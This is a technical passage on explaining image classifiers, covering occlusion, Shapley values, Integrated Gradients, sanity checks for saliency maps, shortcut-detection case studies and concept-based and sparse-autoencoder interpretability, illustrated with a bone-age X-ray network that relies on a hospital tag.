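*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a moving grey square to measure their importance. Each position requires another run of the model, so a 224 × 224 pixel image takes 196 runs with non-overlapping 16 × 16 patches and 50,176 with single pixels. Occlusion changes the image, so it needs the same controls as pasting in a tag, and the colour of the patch can affect the result.

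The size of the covered patch also affects which areas an occlusion map highlights. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), an interactive article from Google's PAIR research group, describes a cat-or-dog classifier trained on data in which every cat photograph had a watermark. Covering the watermarked corner with a large black box changed the prediction from cat to dog. With smaller boxes, the occlusion map no longer highlighted that corner, because it showed only the effect of covering one box at a time.

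Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by removing parts in combination. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are present, and let d be the number of parts. The value of part i is

φᵢ = Σₛ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This is the average change in the score when part i is added, over all the orders in which the parts could be added. An exact calculation for 20 parts needs 2²⁰ sets, or about a million. Software therefore groups pixels into patches called superpixels and samples some of the sets. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values in this way. LIME also hides random superpixels, but it fits a simple linear model to the results with different weights, so its values are generally not Shapley values.

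The user must also choose whether the software fills an absent part of the image with a fixed reference or with content that is plausible given the rest of the image. The two options can give different importance values when the parts of an image are correlated, as they almost always are.

### Why importance differs from the effect of an edit

Suppose that x₁ is 1 when a hospital tag is present, x₂ is 1 when the image has a certain scanner's contrast, and a network's score for pre-puberty is

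f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose a model's score depends on two visual features, one of them a tag, through f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing. The score is 1 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) averages each input's gradient along the points (α, α), where the score is max(0, 2α − 1). Each gradient is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, so each input gets 0.5, and the two values add up to the score of 1, as the method requires. Removing either feature would reduce the score to 0, so the tag's value of 0.5 does not mean that removing the tag would halve the score.

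A second network has the score g = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so either cue alone is enough. The table gives the value each method assigns to each input at (1, 1).

| | f: both cues needed | g: either cue enough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in score when that input is removed | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are the same for both networks, although removing the tag eliminates the score in one and has no effect in the other. The plain gradient matches the last row here only by coincidence. In the earlier example with the flat region, the gradient was zero for an input whose removal would have completely changed the output.

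An input can also be essential even when a method assigns it zero importance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to x₁ and nothing to x₂, while Shapley values give each 0.5. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Neither answer is enough for an investigator who wants to know what the function relies on, because setting x₂ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

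Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide a total among the inputs, but an input's share does not predict what happens when that input changes. Reliance, as defined for the hospital tag, is the effect of such a change. An investigator can therefore use a heatmap to choose which edit to try, but still has to make the edit and measure the result.

### Vision transformers and models that answer in text

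A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels typically gives 196 tokens. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others, and an attention map displays these weights. Obtaining them takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them. A method called attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying together one matrix, (A + I)/2, for each layer, where A holds that layer's weights and I represents the information that each token carries forward unchanged.

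Attention weights describe how a model mixes information, but not how later layers use it. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which different attention patterns led to nearly the same predictions. Rollout doesn't involve a class score, so it gives an image the same map whether the class is pre-puberty or late puberty. Versions of LRP for transformers start from the score of a chosen class. The term "attention maps" can be confusing, since Serianni and colleagues use it for maps computed with Grad-CAM.

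Transformers also allow a cleaner form of occlusion, because a token can be deleted without filling the gap, so the result can't be a reaction to a grey square. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) deleted one token at a time and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct class. For 196 tokens, this takes 197 runs, including one with the full image. They then divided the average influence of the tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, and treated a ratio above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. Deleting single tokens has the same weakness as a fine occlusion grid. If a tag spans four tokens and any three are enough to recognise it, deleting any one of them will have little effect, so the investigator has to delete all four together.

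A model that replies in sentences has no single class score, so the user must choose a number to explain. For the reply "late puberty", this could be the log-probability of the word "late" or of the whole reply. Selvaraju and colleagues did this when they applied Grad-CAM to image captions and to answers about images. Because a model may word its reply differently each time, the user should keep the reply's text fixed while removing parts of the image.

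The words of the question are inputs too. In the mirage experiments, models answered many questions without any image. If software computes a map over the image alone and rescales it so that the highest value is always bright red, the map will show a red region even if nearly all of the answer came from the question. Measuring the importance of image tokens and question tokens on one scale would reveal this. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely unsolved, partly because hundreds of gradient computations take a lot of compute at that size, and partly because it is unclear whether the unit should be a word fragment, a sentence or a document.

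### Disagreement on the same image

Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, applied nine methods to one ResNet-50 classifier. On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, the overlap between the Grad-CAM and LIME maps (the area both highlight divided by the area at least one highlights) was often below 0.4. At 0.4, two regions of equal size each share about 57% of their area with the other. Other pairs of methods had similarly low overlap.

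Grad-CAM marked broad areas around an object's most distinctive parts, Integrated Gradients marked scattered pixels and edges, and LIME and KernelSHAP marked blocks that often included background. Some of the disagreement between the maps therefore comes from comparing coarse regions with fine ones.

Somani and Prasad also compared each method's maps with the outlines of the objects. On Pascal VOC, the overlap was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, 0.46 for LIME, 0.44 for occlusion and 0.40 for KernelSHAP. These figures do not show which method describes the network best, because an accurate map of a network that relies on the background should highlight the background rather than the object.

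Sarpong and Commey suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability, but not as proof. In the two-input example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly but still fail to distinguish the two networks. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the image into the same units, then comparing the methods' baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks should be reported as a real disagreement.

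### Choosing a method and recording its settings

The choice should follow from what the investigator wants to know.

| Aim | Method | Runs per map | Settings that change the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find pixels where a tiny change matters | Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Output, added noise |
| Share out the difference from a reference image | Integrated Gradients | 20–300 of each | Baseline, path, number of points |
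| Find the broad region that supports a class | Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Layer, class |
| Trace a score back through the layers | LRP | About 1 of each | Rule for each layer |
| Measure the effect of losing one part | Occlusion or token removal | 1 forward per part, plus 1 | Patch size and fill, or tokens removed |
| Average a part's effect over many combinations | Shapley values | Up to 2ᵈ forward | Parts, meaning of "absent", sample size |

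For the bone-age network, an investigator who doesn't yet suspect a particular feature could start with Grad-CAM on a few hundred X-rays, because it takes little compute and a tag tends to appear in the same corner. If the heatmaps are often bright in that corner, Integrated Gradients may show whether the letters stand out. Even if the corner is dark, the investigator should then cover the whole tag and measure the spurious score.

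Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item record for any published heatmap. Eight items cover the model and the exact output, the units and display, the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling plan, the method's mathematical properties, the approximation error, and known weaknesses. The other two are tests of whether the map depends on the model and whether it matches the model's behaviour. Their example for Integrated Gradients specifies a ResNet-50, the score before the softmax, a baseline blurred with a width of 30 pixels, and 200 points on the path, which gives an error below 1% compared with using 2,000 points.

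The display settings need as much care as the formula. Taking absolute values makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it, and cutting off low values can erase a faint tag from the map. An investigator should fix all these settings before looking at the maps and keep every map produced, because trying six baselines and saving only the most convincing map selects for what people expect to see.

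## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but an unfaithful map can still look right. If a map of the bone-age network highlighted the finger joints and the wrist, a radiologist would probably approve of it, even if the network had used only the hospital tag.

An investigator should therefore test the attribution method before interpreting its maps. Researchers do this by randomizing the network's weights and checking that the map changes, by deleting the pixels the map highlights and checking that the prediction changes, or by trying the method on networks that they already know rely on particular features.

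### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, working from the last layer back to the first, and recomputed the heatmap (also called a saliency map) after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot help anyone find a fault in that learning.

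Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each layer during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

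The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were displayed. When the researchers kept the positive and negative signs of the values, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When they took absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero importance whatever the weights are, so an untrained network's map of a hand X-ray could still trace the pale bones.

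Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction, and Integrated Gradients showed the digit's shape.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

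A method that works can still fail these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A correct map of a trained network should mark the digit, but an untrained network may also respond most strongly there, so a working method can produce similar maps for both networks and fail the test.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso in the trained network, but marked both photographs in an untrained one. Guided Backpropagation thus passed a version of the test it had failed in 2018. They showed this on example images, without an overall score. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable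 AI a Myth?* (2023) cites their work to argue that failing on one task does not show that a method is insensitive to the weights in general.

A useless method can also pass a randomization test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examined a common measure of similarity between two maps, which depends on how their pixel values vary together. Two maps of pure noise score close to zero on this measure, and the test counts that as a complete change. A program that drew random dots for every image would therefore get one of the best possible results. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

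Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the early layers and g is the later ones. If φ does not respond to a certain pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map gives that pixel zero importance both before and after g is randomised. Randomising all the layers avoids this problem, but not the one about noise.

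A pass therefore rules out only one kind of failure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low correlation shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, and such maps could still mark the wrong regions.

### Deleting the marked pixels

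A deletion test compares the map with the model's behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, describe one version. Software ranks the pixels by importance and replaces them with a neutral value, 5% at a time, starting with the most important. It then repeats the process starting with the least important. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. The score is

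D = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here Mᵢ is 1 if the model still makes its original prediction after i steps of the first run, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for the second run, and n is the number of steps. The last factor gives early steps more weight. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth about 0.17. If removing the top 5% of pixels permanently changes the prediction, while removing the least important half leaves it unchanged, the score is at least 5.1 out of a possible 5.5. A random ranking scores about zero on average.

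Deletion and randomisation tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders. When Binder and colleagues replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had done worse than the latter two under randomisation.

Neither order is decisive. An image with a third of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because of the damage rather than the lost evidence. The result can also depend on what replaces the missing pixels, as in any occlusion experiment. A deletion test also doesn't show whether the model should rely on the evidence, so a map that marks the hospital tag should score well if the network relies on the tag.

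### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known case of a heatmap exposing a shortcut comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local edge patterns in eight regions of the image and applies a linear rule to the summaries. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

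The researchers computed heatmaps for both classifiers with LRP. The network's map marked the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The researchers then searched the collection and found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Apparently nobody had noticed them before.

They then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labelled a picture of a sports car on a green meadow "horse", but only after they pasted the tag into it. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrated these effects with individual images and did not report a rate like the spurious score, so it is unclear how often the tag alone determined the label. Many of the other horse photographs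 came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on hurdles and similar surroundings.

They also grouped many heatmaps by computer, which led them to a different shortcut in the neural network.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the heatmap in the horse study marked the tag because the classifier used it or only because the tag stood out. They made three training collections from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each class, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks.

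The researchers trained convolutional networks on each of the three collections, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested each network on all three. The table gives the average AUC.

| Training collection | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on 50/50 | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
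| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUC of the networks from the first collection fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The networks from the second collection did equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for every test image, with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all five attribution methods and all three types of network. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark whether or not a network had learned to use it to predict the class.

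The next table compares the networks from the first two collections and gives R², the percentage of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains. Deconvolution is related to Guided Backpropagation, Gradient SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines, and the two LRP rows use different rules.

| | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark predicted the class in training |
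|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 68 | 2 |
| LRP, ε rule | 70 | 3 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 67 | 3 |
| Edge filter | 39 | 0 |
| Brightness of the image itself | 51 | 0 |

The attribution methods behaved much like the last two rows, which training cannot affect because they involve no network. When the researchers included the networks trained without watermarks, the watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation and the training collection explained 8–31%. Most of this larger training effect came from those networks, whose maps marked the watermark most strongly.

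Clark and colleagues attribute the results to salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. To separate the effect of sharp edges from that of brightness, they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, which barely changed the visible image or the networks' accuracy. Gradient SHAP and LRP's ε rule then gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark, as did Integrated Gradients in most cases. These methods therefore respond strongly to the numbers that encode brightness. Deconvolution and LRP's αβ rule still marked the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

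The study used only one type of convolutional network and the default settings of each method, and it did not test Grad-CAM. It also took absolute values, which had hidden the effect of randomisation in the 2018 study. The networks trained without watermarks are not a clean control, because watermarks still affected their output. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the first test set, so a heatmap that marks the watermark for these networks is partly right. The comparison between the first two collections is fairer, and the effect of training was smallest there.

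#### Why the horse finding survives

The heatmap gave Lapuschkin and colleagues a reason to try editing the tag, and their conclusion rests on both the heatmap and the edit. A pale tag with sharp letters might be bright on the heatmap of almost any classifier, but cutting out and pasting in the tag changed the predictions, and no property of the heatmap can explain that change.

A bright patch on an untested heatmap may be weak evidence that the model relies on that feature. Suppose that one in ten bone-age networks relies on the tag, and that a heatmap method marks the tag for 95% of those networks and 90% of the others. A marked tag then raises the probability that a network relies on it from 10% to only about 10.5%.

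To make the map more informative, the investigator could train a second bone-age network on the same X-rays, with the tag spread evenly over the five classes, and compare the two networks' maps of the same image. Any difference in the tagged corner would come from training, since the tag is equally prominent in the image given to both networks. This requires access to the training data, which an outside inspector may not have.

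### Features that help without predicting the label

A model can also use a feature that has no connection with the label. Statisticians call it a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Let y be the quantity to predict, let d be a disturbance unrelated to y, and suppose that the model receives

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. If d has nine times the variance of y, the best linear model explains 10% of the variation in y with x₁ alone and none with x₂ alone.

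For example, if y = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns an importance of 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. In absolute values, x₂ receives 43% of the total importance, although it carries no information about y by itself. This map would pass a deletion test, because setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 4.

The map correctly shows that the model relies on x₂, but that doesn't make x₂ a shortcut. In the bone-age example, x₂ could be the brightness of the empty margin, which a network might subtract to correct for the scanner's exposure. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a model that uses a feature in this way could make it less accurate. Their networks trained with watermarks on half of each class may have similarly used the watermark to recover the parts of the animal beneath it.

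An investigator has to examine the data as well as the model to distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. If all five age classes have the same average margin brightness, the margin alone does not help predict the class. A suppressor can still cause errors in a new setting. If another scanner brightens the margin by 2 units more than the hand, the model's answer will be wrong by 2.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

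The failures described so far concern particular methods and images. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the change from the baseline output. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

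Suppose an inspector uses such a method to decide whether small changes to a feature affect the output. Let the sensitivity be the probability, in the worst case, that she correctly flags a feature that matters, and let the specificity be the probability, again in the worst case, that she correctly clears one that does not. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An inspector who flagged each feature at random with 90% probability would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. No rule based only on the importance value can guarantee a better combination.

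An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose three models all output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 1. The first model's output rises steadily. The second's reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat. The third's climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the importance to be 1 − 0 = 1 in all three cases. Yet near x = 1, a small increase in the feature raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The importance value depends on how the output changes between the baseline and the input, which can differ from how it changes close to the input.

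The proof requires a class of models that includes such bent lines, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and a baseline outside the range of changes in question. Some errors also occur on average and in much simpler models. For one family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the importance value disagrees with the direction of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

The theorems do not cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, which can be used to answer the question reliably for sufficiently small changes. Most methods also work for linear models. A worst-case result does not show that Integrated Gradients fails on the networks people train, because training might tend to produce networks that the method explains well.

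Bilodeau and colleagues therefore used three standard collections of small images to test how well heatmap methods predict whether changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range has an unusually large effect on the output. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. This is weaker evidence about hospital tags, because they cover many pixels that appear and disappear together.

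Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They count a pixel as influential if changing it by up to 5% moves the output by at least 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the feature does, about five random changes are enough to detect a single influential pixel with 92% probability. For ten pixels that may act in combination, they estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with more pixels. Testing a suspected tag takes only one extra run per X-ray because the investigator already knows which change to make.

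### Training a network to produce approved heatmaps

Some developers use heatmaps during training. They ask people to outline the proper evidence in each image and add a penalty to the loss when the map marks anything else:

total loss = classification loss + λ · map penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a network with the right map will also use the right evidence.

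Dembinsky and colleagues tested this on images of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They also made test images in which it matched only by chance.

Two of their training methods penalised the heatmap, one for marking anything outside the clothing and the other for differing from the clothing's outline. On average, these methods raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy on the images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The researchers chose λ to maximise this accuracy, so the 1.6-point gain may be an overestimate.

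Another method used the same outlines but not the maps. It also trained the network on copies of the images that showed only the clothing on a plain background. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. It worked best for the corner square and strongly predictive backgrounds, which the plain background removes, and less well for the colour cast, which also tints the clothing.

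Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by testing the networks on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut. Training on isolated clothing shifted performance towards the clothing most consistently. The map penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their training methods on images where the corner square matched the class 95% of the time. The network became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the clothing, and its maps shifted towards the clothing too. But the deletion score fell for all the attribution methods. They suggest that the maps had shifted more than the network's behaviour had, so the maps no longer showed how much the network still depended on the square.

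The images were small and artificial, and the penalties acted only on plain gradient maps. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, an earlier study that included medical images, reached a compatible result. Training networks to ignore distracting features outside regions that experts had marked improved accuracy on test images that differed from the training images, but the improvement did not closely track how far the maps had moved towards those regions.

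An inspector who receives convincing heatmaps from a developer should therefore ask whether the developer used heatmaps in training. If so, the maps partly show how well the network learned to avoid the penalty. Testing the bone-age network on images with only the bones, or only the tag, would give better evidence of what it uses.

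## Reading the units and concepts inside a vision network

A heatmap shows where in an image a network responds, but not what it responds to. To find that out, researchers look inside the network for single units, or directions in its internal values, that respond to a feature people can recognise. If the bone-age network had a unit that responded only to hospital tags, an inspector might discover the shortcut without having suspected the tags.

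### Pictures that activate a unit

The simplest procedure is to run the network on a large collection of existing images, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and display the few that activate it most. For a channel, the response is usually the average over its grid of values. A person then decides what the displayed images have in common.

The images that activate a unit most strongly may share several features. In the tagged training collection, every X-ray with a tag also shows a pre-puberty hand, so a unit whose top images all carry tags could be responding to the tag or to the young bones. Finding out which requires images that have one feature without the other, such as tagged X-rays of older patients.

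Feature visualisation instead synthesises an image for the unit. Software starts with random noise x and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's activation a:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of each step. Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise to a person. Developers therefore shift and rotate the image between steps and add penalties that favour smoother pictures.

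Supporters hoped these pictures would isolate the cause of a unit's response. For example, photographs of dogs nearly always show the eyes and the face together, but a synthesised image might contain only eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) doubted this because the penalties help shape the picture, and because knowing where a function is highest gives little information about its values elsewhere. In 2023 Geirhos and colleagues showed that synthesised pictures can misrepresent what a unit does.

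### Labelling units automatically

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, starts with images in which people have outlined and named many objects, parts and textures. Software compares the area where a unit is active with each outlined area and labels the unit with the best-matching name. If the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, the outline of a sign covers 800, and 600 belong to both, the overlap is 600 out of the 1,200 pixels in either area, or 0.5. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels can be no better than the list of concepts. If the list has no entry for hospital tags, a unit that responds to them might be labelled "sign".

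CLIP-Dissect labels a unit without needing outlines. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to score how well each image fits each phrase on a list the user supplies. It then picks the phrase whose scores most closely follow the unit's activity across the images. MILAN instead writes its own description of the image regions where the unit is active. Its developers checked these descriptions against ones people had written.

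### Testing a chosen concept as a direction

A network may represent a concept with a pattern across many units. Been Kim and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2018, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user collects examples of a concept, such as 100 X-rays with a tag, and 100 X-rays without it. Software trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the internal values h at one layer. The direction v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the tagged examples. The software then measures whether a small step along v would raise the score sₖ of class k:

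TCAV score = share of images in class k for which ∇sₖ(h) · v > 0

If the step raises the pre-puberty score for 180 of 200 pre-puberty X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.9. Random sets of images also produce directions, so the user has to repeat the calculation with many random sets and check that the tag's score differs from the random sets' scores.

The score measures how often the effect is positive, not how large it is, so 0.9 could describe a trivial influence. The direction also captures whatever else distinguishes the two sets. If the tagged examples all show younger children, v will point partly towards young bones. Researchers have tried concept vectors with users and built formal specifications on similar directions, but both uses depend on having the right examples.

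Every one of these methods leaves something to human judgement.

| Method | What software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating images | Ranks a collection of images | What the top images share |
| Feature visualisation | Synthesises an image | The penalties, and what the picture shows |
| Network Dissection | Compares active areas with outlines | The list of concepts, and the outlines |
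| CLIP-Dissect | Compares activity with phrases | The list of phrases |
| TCAV | Finds a direction and its effect on a class | The concept, and the example images |

### Whether people can predict a unit's behaviour

An inspector who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, defines the utility of an explanation as

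P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues measured this difference in an experiment. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, and made two versions of each by covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one version the square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. Depending on their group, they saw nine pictures synthesised for the unit, nine natural images, a mixture, partly blurred images, or none.

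The study covered more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Workers who saw synthesised pictures chose correctly in 67% of trials, compared with 66–67% for those who saw other kinds of picture. Those who saw no pictures still scored 60%, probably because covering the main object is often the more damaging choice. The synthesised pictures therefore raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points over seeing no pictures. The two researchers, who knew the task well, performed about the same as the crowd workers.

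Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then tested whether better networks have more readable units. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then judged which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

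With natural images as the explanation, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No newer or larger model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Synthesised images helped less than natural ones for every model tested with both.

The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the maximum. These images still activate the unit more than almost all others, yet accuracy fell sharply with natural images and nearly to chance with synthesised ones. Participants had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images, and ordinary clinical X-rays seldom resemble those.

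These results describe single units in networks that are now several years old. The researchers acknowledged that a network might represent features across groups of units, which their test would miss.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

When a network needs to represent more features than it has units, it can give each feature its own combination of units, so that different features share units. Researchers call this superposition. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as the source of units that respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs.

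Suppose two units represent three features. A hospital tag adds (1, 0) to their activity, a ring on a finger adds (0, 1), and a plaster cast adds (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both tags and casts. The network can still tell the three features apart as long as they rarely appear together, but a tag and a ring in the same X-ray give (1, 1), which looks like an unusually strong signal for a cast.

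The most activating images can hide this. Tags activate the first unit more than casts do, so its top nine images might all show tags. An inspector would then label it "tag" and miss that it also responds to casts.

Whether people describe a unit as responding to one thing or several also depends on the words they have. A unit that responds to tags and rings, for example, may simply detect bright objects with sharp edges. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples, so the set of images that activate a unit is also a concept.

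### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values h as a few active entries from a long list. In its standard form, the encoder computes the entries z and the decoder uses them to rebuild the internal values:

z = max(0, E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are grids of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Column k of D, written dₖ, is the direction in the model's internal values that belongs to entry k. Training minimises

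‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt values. The second penalizes every active entry, and λ sets how strongly. A variant called Top-K has no second term and keeps only the K largest entries.

In the example with two units, an autoencoder could learn three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It could rebuild a cast by setting the first two entries to 0.7 each, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or by setting the third entry to 1, for a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favours a separate entry for casts. But when a tag and a ring appear together, the autoencoder would mistakenly encode them as a cast, because the penalty for rebuilding (1, 1) is 2λ with the first two entries and only about 1.43λ with the cast entry alone.

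*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three failures that researchers have found in trained autoencoders. One concept may split across several entries. A general entry may stop responding in cases that a more specialised entry covers. Concepts that often occur together may merge into one entry. The loss contains no term for whether a person would recognise an entry, so training does not directly discourage these failures.

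Zhang and colleagues also describe a geometric limit. In the standard form, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. If an internal value measures an X-ray's brightness, one entry can pick out "brighter than 40", and requiring two entries to be active can pick out "between 40 and 60". But no set of entries that must all be active can pick out "very dark or very bright" X-rays without also including those in between.

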